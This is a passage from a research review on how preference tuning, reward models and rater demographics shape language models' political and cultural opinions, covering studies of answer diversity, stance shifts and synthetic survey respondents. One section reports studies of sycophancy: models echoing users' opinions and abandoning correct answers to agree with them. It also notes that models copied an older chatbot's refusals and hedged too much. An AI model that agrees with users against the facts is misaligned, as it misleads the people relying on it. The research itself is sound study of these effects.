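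The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher among participants in Africa. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unrestricted ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also gave quite different rankings.

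Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who lets a few people choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched samples, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and calculated how well it suited the population. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed groups of 100.

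Groups of 100 white Americans, however, chose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse for people who were not white. The population average can rise while a minority loses because the majority makes up most of that average. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one in the US sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

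A larger study found that preferences among models varied more with age than with politics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected ratings of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and the UK. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells participant recruitment and supplied the participants for this study, but they have released the data for others to check.

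These participants chose their own conversation topics, and most were judging how well a model had helped them. Political differences might be larger if every one were about abortion or guns.

Models also behave differently when they are tuned on different groups' preferences, as *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated the models' answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did.

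### Datasets with wider participation

Researchers have tried to correct the narrow choice of raters in newer datasets by recruiting more varied raters or by starting from existing surveys. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, took the first approach with Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. They hired raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced a subset of 2,215 raters on age, gender and ethnicity. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM, PLURAL and the data Anthropic published in 2022 for training a helpful and harmless assistant.

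| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Not in English | Source of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | Paid raters |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | Paid participants |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | Paid raters |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | About 500,000 | 0% | A language model, from survey answers |

Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts. The two older datasets have one rater per prompt, so researchers can't tell whether an unusual judgment is a mistake or a view many people share.

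Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, matching each country on sex, age and education. They gave a language model each respondent's profile and survey answers and had it generate a request for advice, a reply that fitted those answers and a reply that did not. They treated the fitting reply as the one the respondent would prefer.

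This approach reaches people who would never sign up for a rating website, but it adds measurement error because the respondents never saw either reply. A simple program identified which of five countries respondents came from with 89% accuracy using their original answers and 78% using the replies, so the conversion lost some information. With 100 people per country, the sampling error alone is up to 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

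Models could still learn something from the judgments. Agarwal and colleagues tuned a small Llama model separately on data from each of five countries, then tested the tuned models on workplace and social dilemmas from a different study of national cultures. Tuning reduced the error in matching a country's scores by up to 27.7%. Evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan also judged the tuned models' replies more typical of their countries' values than the comparison models' replies.

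### What raters cannot control

A rater's choice depends on instructions that someone else wrote. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Its researchers also answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the model was aligned partly with the researchers' preferences. The instructions also told raters to reward humility about what the model could know, and OpenAI suspects this made InstructGPT hedge too much. A model's refusal to take sides on a survey question may therefore reflect a company's guidelines rather than its raters' opinions.

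Developers can let the public help write the guidelines. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a method that draws a model's written principles from public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. However, the people who join a deliberation are also a selected group.

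Raters can choose only from the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people to be nationally representative of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four possible replies to each. One reply came from a Llama model, and the researchers prepared the other three to express opposing values or a balance between them. People's choices varied widely within every country on the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

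In English, nearly all the replies of 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets of four contained a reply expressing traditional values. Asking for four replies with diverse values in a single prompt raised that to 60%.

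If a religious rater has to choose between two secular replies to someone in mourning, the rater will probably pick the warmer or better-written one, and the reward model will learn about style. Hiring more religious raters would not help. The problem resembles a survey question that leaves out an answer many respondents would have given.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the variety of replies matters for training. They had GPT-4o choose which reply to each of PRISM's opening messages better expressed particular values, such as traditional ones, and then tuned Llama models on these choices. When the training replies were written independently, GPT-4o preferred the tuned models' answers to the original models' only about half the time, close to chance. When the training replies were deliberately varied, it preferred the tuned models' answers about 70% to 90% of the time.

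Developers often use a language model as a judge, as that experiment used GPT-4o, because it is much cheaper than paying people. On 120 hand-labeled comparisons, GPT-4o chose correctly 85.8% of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 78.3% on the other scale. A model judge's errors may favor one side, and it has no demographics for researchers to compare with a census. Any preferences it adds come from its own training text and raters and from the instructions in its prompt.

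### Whose opinions reward models favor

A reward model stands between the raters and the tuned model, so its scores might reveal which opinions the judgments favored. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models with public weights on 493 questions from OpinionQA, and also on PRISM. Elle gave each reward model a question with one answer at a time and turned the scores r into an answer distribution:

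share of answer i = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

This avoids refusals, since a reward model returns a number for any answer. The overall match varied greatly between reward models, from 0.732 to 0.930 on PRISM, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models tended to rank American demographic groups in a similar order. The average correlation between their rankings on OpinionQA was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

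The groups whose opinions were closest to the reward models' included people earning under $30,000, people with a high school education and Southerners. Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and people at both ends of the political scale were among the furthest. Describing a group in the prompt had little effect, and most reward models matched the groups' opinions better without the description.

Elle treats the consistent ranking as a social bias, but it may have a simpler cause. The ranking looks much like that of base models, which could result from answers spread evenly across the options. The formula above can easily produce such answers: if two options have scores of 1.2 and 1.0, their shares are 55% and 45%. Multiplying both scores by ten would change the shares to 88% and 12% without changing which option scores higher, and a developer could cancel the effect on training by adjusting another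 setting. So which group appears closest to the reward model may depend partly on the scale of the scores. Ranking the groups by their distance from an even spread would test this.

Even if the ranking is real, it is not evidence that reward models favor the opinions of well-paid graduates. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, from open reward models, so the ranking may not apply to the private ones that large companies use.

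Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked where a reward model's preferences come from. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on people's judgments. The researchers examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how highly the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family".

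The Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The difference was medium, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 2.3 achievement words for Llama and none for Gemma. When one developer trained a model of each kind on the same judgments, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

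The same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the base versions of Llama and Gemma. To see whether judgments could remove it, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small tuned versions of each, using identical data and settings. The difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models was largest at the start. With 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of it.

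That amount was not always enough. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, differed strikingly from each other even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers used a training method that may preserve more of the original model.

Reward models built on Llama and Gemma had different preferences even when trained on the same judgments, which contradicts the view that tuned models simply reproduce their raters' preferences. The raters did have an effect, since more judgments usually brought the two models closer together. The evidence comes from one-word answers and, in the controlled experiments, from models with two or three billion parameters, so opinions about gun control or immigration may not persist as strongly. Still, developers who want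 to change a model's opinions can't rely on changing the raters alone.

### Reweighting ratings to a population

Developers could still correct an unbalanced group of raters with the methods that pollsters use. Petrova and colleagues did this when they ranked models, adjusting their results to US and UK census data. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare the same two answers, A and B:

| Age | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight | Prefer A |
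|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 60% |
| 35 to 54 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 55 and over | 5% | 40% | 8 | 30% |

Without weights, A wins with 0.70 × 60 + 0.25 × 45 + 0.05 × 30 = 54.75%. With weights, A gets 0.30 × 60 + 0.30 × 45 + 0.40 × 30 = 43.5%, so B wins. To apply the weights in training, a developer would multiply each comparison's contribution to the reward model's error by the rater's weight. In the standard design, the score of A minus the score of B would change from ln(0.5475/0.4525) = 0.19 to ln(0.435/0.565) = −0.26. If some raters made more comparisons than others, the developer would also have to divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they made.

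The correction makes the estimate much less precise, because each of the 50 oldest raters now counts almost 19 times as much as one of the youngest. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 3.7, so the 1,000 ratings give about as much precision as 270 equally weighted ones. The margin of error rises from 3 points to 6, and B's lead is only slightly larger than that.

Weighting can also make the result worse. Suppose 55% of all people aged 55 and over would prefer A, but only 30% of the few who sign up for a rating website do. The true population figure is then 0.30 × 60 + 0.30 × 45 + 0.40 × 55 = 53.5%. The weighted result is wrong by ten points, compared with about one point for the unweighted result.

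Weighting cannot represent a group that has no raters. None of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey was 65 or over. A developer could combine that age group with the next younger one, but this assumes that people of 70 would judge as people of 60 do. Weighting also cannot restore a view that was missing from both answers a rater compared, or undo the effect of instructing every rater to prefer the same kind of reply.

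Population weights also favor the majority when groups disagree. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and 90% of its members prefer B, while 60% of everyone else prefer A. A wins with 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 60% = 57.5%, even if the question is how to describe that group. OpenAI suggested in the InstructGPT paper that a minority's judgments might deserve extra weight when a text particularly affects its members, but a census can't determine how large that extra weight should be.

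## Which training stage shifts the opinions

Even if the raters were weighted to match the population perfectly, a tuned model would not divide its answers as the population does. Preference tuning tends to turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model, whoever the raters are. Comparing a model before and after tuning can therefore show both a shift toward some group's opinions and a loss of variety in the answers. Researchers disagree about which training stage is responsible, partly because some measured the shift and others measured the loss of variety.

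### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Standard preference tuning raises the average reward of a model's answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B). At the best trade-off, moving a little more probability from B to A gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty, so

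r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(tuned A / starting A) − ln(tuned B / starting B)]

Here "tuned A" is the tuned model's probability of giving answer A. Rearranging gives

tuned odds of A = starting odds of A × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the reward model fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1), or about 58. A model that started at even odds would then give answer A 98% of the time.

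| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | Tuned model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.9% |

If β = 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it would reproduce the raters' split. Developers have good reason to use smaller values, because otherwise a badly written answer that a quarter of raters preferred would appear a quarter of the time. But smaller values also remove minority opinions.

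The result also depends on how often the starting model gives each answer. If it gives answer A 10% of the time, the same 60% majority raises that share to 87%, but a share of 1% rises only to 37%. A view that was rare before preference tuning can therefore stay a minority view even though most raters prefer it.

DPO optimizes the same objective, so in theory it has the same solution. But the formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real training often stops earlier. Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values of β kept their DPO models closer to the starting model, the reverse of what the formula implies. Some methods drop the penalty. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has none, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Without a penalty, the best strategy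 is to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the proportions in its examples, as next-token training does. In theory this preserves the variety in the examples, but that variety may be limited if a single older chatbot wrote most of them.

### Loss of spread

A single resemblance score doesn't show whether tuning made a model favor the majority view more strongly or switch to the minority view. Suppose the public splits 60/40 on a policy and a base model splits 55/45. If one tuned version splits 95/5 and another splits 45/55, the first is 35 points from the public and the second only 15, even though the first still favors the majority view and the second doesn't.

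The loss of spread is the better-documented change. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked it across four public versions of Olmo 3 7B. They ran each of 4,442 prompts, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times on each version and counted the prompts for which one answer made up more than 65% of its replies.

| Version | Prompts with one dominant answer |
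|---|---|
| Base | 17.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 35.8% |
| After DPO | 46.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for a little over half of the total increase. That figure covers two rounds, because Olmo's developers started the second from a model they had already fine-tuned. The last stage rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Variety still fell during that stage, so a model can lose variety on a subject without any rater having judged an answer about it.

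Vo and colleagues also put each question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Dominant answers that mostly persisted across these situations were about as common in the base model (9.8% of prompts) as in the final one (12.6%). Dominant answers that did not persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of prompts. Most of the increase in dominant answers therefore depended on the wording of the prompt, which is another reason to distrust a survey result from a single prompt.

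Choosing a butterfly is not the same as expressing an opinion on immigration. Base models also don't always give varied answers. When asked for a random number, the base version gave 1 every time, while the fine-tuned version gave 42 in 73% of replies. The fine-tuned version's training data include an example in which the assistant picks 42.

The results on survey questions are similar. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the share of the models' answers that would have to change to match Pew's figures on the economy. They averaged this share over the models' default answers and the answers the models gave as members of six groups.

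| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 46% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27% | 43% |

An even spread over the options would have scored 27%, so the base models barely beat it on this measure. They did better on a measure that accounted for the order of the options, beating an even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons. The tuned models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' replies, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 to make their replies more varied.

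### Partisan text before and after tuning

A base model can be partisan in individual replies without leaning to either side overall. *The Neutral Mask* compares how the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 unfinished sentences. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned version described both subjects neutrally.

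The comparison also covered the models' internal numbers. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. The 84 prompts' positions along this direction had a standard deviation of 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the tuned one. The positions were less spread out in the tuned model, but this doesn't show a move toward either party. The direction came from the tuned model, so a base model's position on it has no clear partisan meaning.

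Tuning seems to have left the partisan information in place, since pushing the tuned model along the full partisan direction in the earlier work made it reverse its stance on some issues. Strengthening an internal feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", but the tuned model still described them neutrally. *The Neutral Mask* also points out that a push along the full direction moves the internal partisan score equally in both versions, but this is weak evidence because adding the same quantity to two sets of numbers shifts both by the same amount.

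Meta tuned this model with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the comparison can't show which of them made its replies neutral.

### Stance after supervised fine-tuning

To separate the effects of the training stages, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with three to eight billion parameters, on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by text-davinci-003, the one-sided OpenAI model from the study of American opinion.

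At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics and included whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified every reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. Its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100 replies.

For the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the share of neutral replies on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the share of supportive replies by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced answers, so the model had largely copied an older chatbot's refusals.

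Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning with two standard public datasets and three methods: PPO, which uses a reward model; DPO; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO with no penalty for leaving the starting model. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" change in stance, which is too strong for their own results. With one of the datasets, the share of supportive replies changed as follows:

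| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The largest of these shifts is between Alpaca's 0.15 and WildChat's 0.38. Preference tuning usually moved stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat did.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected replies took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style. This fits the formula, because a reward gap of zero between two stances leaves their odds unchanged.

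To test the explanation, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supportive replies as preferred in one run and the opposing replies as preferred in another. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the smallest Llama model, which they had first tuned on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
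|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

So preference tuning can change a model's stance almost completely when the pairs differ in stance. Bhatia and colleagues think the penalty limited PPO's effect, but by the formula their β of 0.05 was too weak to do that, since even a 60% preference should produce near-unanimity. PPO more likely stopped well short of its end point, because its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was a twentieth of DPO's. The results for PPO on models first tuned on Alpaca are unreliable, because the paper prints identical shifts for a Llama and a Qwen model.

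All of these figures measure a model's stance, not how closely its opinions match a population's. A model that becomes more neutral on immigration could move closer to a public with many undecided people and further from a public with strong views.

### Fine-tuning on two groups' answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to measuring resemblance. They chose 200 OpinionQA questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and did the same for pairs of educational and religious groups. They wrote 25 rewordings of some of the questions and trained three base models on mixtures in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples.

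On the questions covered in training, all three models leaned further toward the majority party than the training mixture did. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model gave the Democratic answer on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either party. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

Supervised fine-tuning alone exaggerated the leanings in the training data about as much as sequences ending in DPO did, though in theory it should reproduce the data's proportions. The exaggeration remained when Liu, Xu and colleagues used the full answer distributions, so it did not come only from counting each model's most likely answer, which would treat a 70/30 Democratic split as entirely Democratic. It was weakest when the last stage was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and rewards those that score better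 than the others. When the models reasoned before answering, their leanings stayed close to the proportions in the data.

They also tested how easily later training could undo a political leaning, using 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that sided with Democrats on 0% to 99% of the questions. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every version back to balance. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become balanced.

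The formula predicts this difference. If equal numbers of pairs favor each side, the reward gap is zero and DPO leaves the starting odds unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the even split in its examples. A partisan model trained with DPO on perfectly balanced preference data should therefore stay partisan.

A smaller model also acquired a larger model's leanings when it was trained on the larger model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions in the training data. Chatbot output is common in fine-tuning data, so this transfer could be one reason models from different companies lean the same way.

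### Resemblance to countries

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with national populations, including base, supervised fine-tuned and preference-tuned models. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven chosen countries had answered, and scored similarity on a Jensen–Shannon measure. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2 was to Americans than to people in three other countries.

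| Compared with | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model's opinions were closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans, and tuning reversed this. The other models changed in similar ways. Tuning did not significantly change how close the models were to Americans relative to Germans or Australians.

This is the most direct evidence that tuning moves models toward American opinion, but it has the same weakness as the early findings about American income groups. If Nigerians were more divided on these questions than Americans, some of the reversal could come just from the models' answers becoming less spread out. Ryan and colleagues did not compare each country's answers with an even spread, which would have shown how much of the reversal this explains.

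The judgments of American raters can't have directly caused the shift in most of these models, because three of the four preference-tuned models learned from GPT-4's judgments and only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's. For Llama 2, the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can't be separated, because Meta did not release the version between the two stages. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of preference tuning made little difference to which countries' opinions a model resembled. Both results could be right if most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning.

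Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which preference tuning did not pass on a reward model's opinions. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag, and had the reward model for a chatbot called Starling score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking correlated strongly with Americans' favorability ratings of the same countries in Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023). But the chatbot tuned with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the reward model's opinions about countries had little effect because the tuning prompts rarely raised such questions.

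### The developer's side in international conflicts

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) argues that geopolitical bias begins after pretraining. Bladon and Bent compared base and tuned models from seven developers, four Chinese and three Western, on invented conflicts between real countries. In one, a country shoots down another's military aircraft after it crosses the border. The model had to say which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent switched the countries' roles and order, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios that usually produced consistent answers.

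Each model's preference for China was measured in log-odds, where 0 means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, close to neutral, while the tuned version scored 2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved the model toward the side associated with its developer. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 3.2%. Only Qwen clearly favored China after tuning, so the result concerns only the direction of the shifts.

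Even the result for Qwen depends on how the model answers. When Bladon and Bent asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China in just over half of 60 replies. The probabilities at the point of choosing still favored China, but by 0.84 instead of 2.91. The base models' results are also hard to interpret. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of 0.0004, so its measured preference compares two answers it would almost never give. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that tuning may have made an existing preference measurable instead of creating it, and they can't say which stage of tuning was responsible.

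### Agreement with the user

Training may also explain why a single sentence about the person asking can change a model's answers. Ryan and colleagues cite a study by Perez and colleagues (2023), which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models express stronger political views and echo users' opinions, a behavior known as sycophancy.

Newer evidence suggests that the habit of agreeing with users begins before tuning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the base versions of three model families agreed with the user's stated opinion in 71% to 72% of scored replies, averaged over three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the internal components that carry the user's opinion were already present in the base model. The ten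 strongest had more than twice as much effect after tuning (0.116 compared with 0.051), while the components that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

The evidence about individual stages conflicts, even for a single model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures how often Olmo 3 7B gave up a right answer for a wrong one to agree with the user. The rate was 78.4% in the base version, fell to 60.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and rose slightly to 63.8% after DPO. However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Preference pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophancy than pairs selected by a simple rule.

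### Norms and personal preferences

Tuning doesn't shift every model's answers in the same direction. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's wishes. For example, a guest in India can wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food is hot. Tuning made Llama and Qwen more likely to put the personal wish first, with a larger change in Llama. It made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the custom, especially Mistral.

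Llama and Mistral come from Western companies and Qwen and DeepSeek from Chinese ones, so the developer's region doesn't explain the split. The result also makes it hard to claim that tuning in general makes models more individualistic, or more Western in that sense. However, the rate of following customs, like the stance measure in *Value Drifts*, doesn't measure how closely a model matches any population. Borah and colleagues also compared tuned models' choices with those of people in five countries, and found that the models could match the majority's choice but not how divided people were.

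### Which differences remain

| Study | Stages it can separate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning | Stance of written replies |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO | Agreement with one of two groups |
| Vo and colleagues | All four stages of Olmo 3 | Loss of spread |
| Ryan and colleagues | Base and tuned; the middle stage for three of four chatbots | Resemblance to seven countries |
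| Bladon and Bent | Base and tuned only | Choice between two countries |
| *The Neutral Mask* | Base and tuned only | Internal partisan signal and written text |
| Borah and colleagues | Base and tuned only | Custom or personal wish |

Some of the disagreement about pretraining arises because some studies examine what a model can express and others examine what it produces by default. *The Neutral Mask* and the work on sycophancy found that the base model already contained the political information and the tendency to agree with users. Bladon and Bent measured which side a model picks when the prompt forces a choice. These findings can be compatible, since a model can learn both sides of an argument in pretraining and acquire a default answer in tuning.

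Averaging explains how the base model in *The Neutral Mask* could write partisan text while most base models in the geopolitical study looked neutral. If half of a model's replies favor each side, the average is neutral even though every reply is one-sided.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning differ in how much they shift opinions mostly because of the data used. Preference tuning moved stances less than supervised fine-tuning on WildChat did when the paired replies differed mainly in style, but it moved them a lot when the replies took opposite sides. Results from public datasets don't show that preference tuning has little effect on opinions in commercial chatbots, because companies may deliberately include pairs that contrast a balanced reply with a partisan one. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that companies disclose only part of how they train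 their models.

Differences in measurement do not explain all the conflicting results. The two results for DPO and sycophancy in Olmo 3 come from different tests, but one showed a slight rise and the other a doubling, which is hard to reconcile without running both tests on the same replies. It is also unclear why tuning moved Llama and Mistral in opposite directions on customs, or why Yi moved against China when the other three Chinese models moved toward it.

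The largest gap in the research is how each training stage affects a model's resemblance to different populations. Vo and colleagues followed every stage but did not use survey questions, while Ryan and colleagues used survey questions but did not distinguish a change of opinion from a narrower spread of answers. Researchers could combine the two designs, since all four versions of Olmo 3 7B are public. They could ask each version the same survey questions, with the options in balanced orders, and report its most likely answers, the spread of its answers, and how far those answers are from each population's, compared with an even spread across the options.

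## Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

A tuned model that gives almost the same default answer every time can't reproduce a divided public. Researchers have tried to restore the variety of answers by prompting the model thousands of times, asking it to answer as a different person in each prompt. They call the results synthetic respondents or silicon samples. When the prompt also includes a real person's earlier survey answers, many call the simulated respondent a digital twin.

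### From profiles to an estimate

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take a real respondent from a survey and list some traits, such as age, race, education and party.
2. Write the traits out as a profile, for example "You are a 52-year-old married white woman with a high school diploma."
3. Add the survey question and record the model's answer.
4. Repeat this for every respondent in the survey.
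5. Average the simulated answers, giving each one the survey weight w of the person whose profile produced it:

estimate = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if simulated respondent i supports a policy and 0 otherwise. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning behind the last step. A model's training text comes from an unrepresentative mix of people, but if the model has learned how each kind of person answers, a researcher can choose the right mix afterwards.

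The weights correct only the mix. Take the earlier raking example, in which 35% of the population are graduates, and 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support a policy. Suppose a researcher simulates equal numbers of each with two models:

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| Model X | 90% | 40% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Model Y | 80% | 60% | 70% | 67% |

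The error after weighting is the sum of each group's error multiplied by its share of the population. For model Y that is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 10 = 10 points. For model X it is 0.35 × 20 − 0.65 × 10 = 0.5 points, so its national figure is almost right, although it makes the gap between the groups 50 points instead of 20. Model X's errors nearly cancel only because of the groups' shares of the national population. In a city where half the adults are graduates, its figure would be off by 5 points.

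*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes the same point about groups defined by sex, age and region. Even when the groups are in the right proportions, the estimate is biased if the answers within them are wrong. Pollsters face a similar problem when the people who answer differ from those in the same weighting group who don't, though pollsters have at least heard from some members of each group.

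### The case for and the case against

Argyle and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, a base model. In their main experiment, they wrote first-person profiles of respondents to the American National Election Studies, giving traits such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They compared how likely GPT-3 was to name each of the two main candidates as the person's vote.

| Election | Republican vote, simulated | Republican vote, survey | Same choice as the person |
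|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so it can't have memorized that result. But vote choice is an easy test when the profile includes the person's party, since roughly nine in ten partisans vote for their own party's candidate. A rule that used only party would do about as well. The match was worst among independents who leaned toward neither party, whose votes such a rule can't predict. The 2020 row has both the highest agreement with individual votes and the largest error in the national total, which shows that the total can become less accurate even as individual predictions improve.

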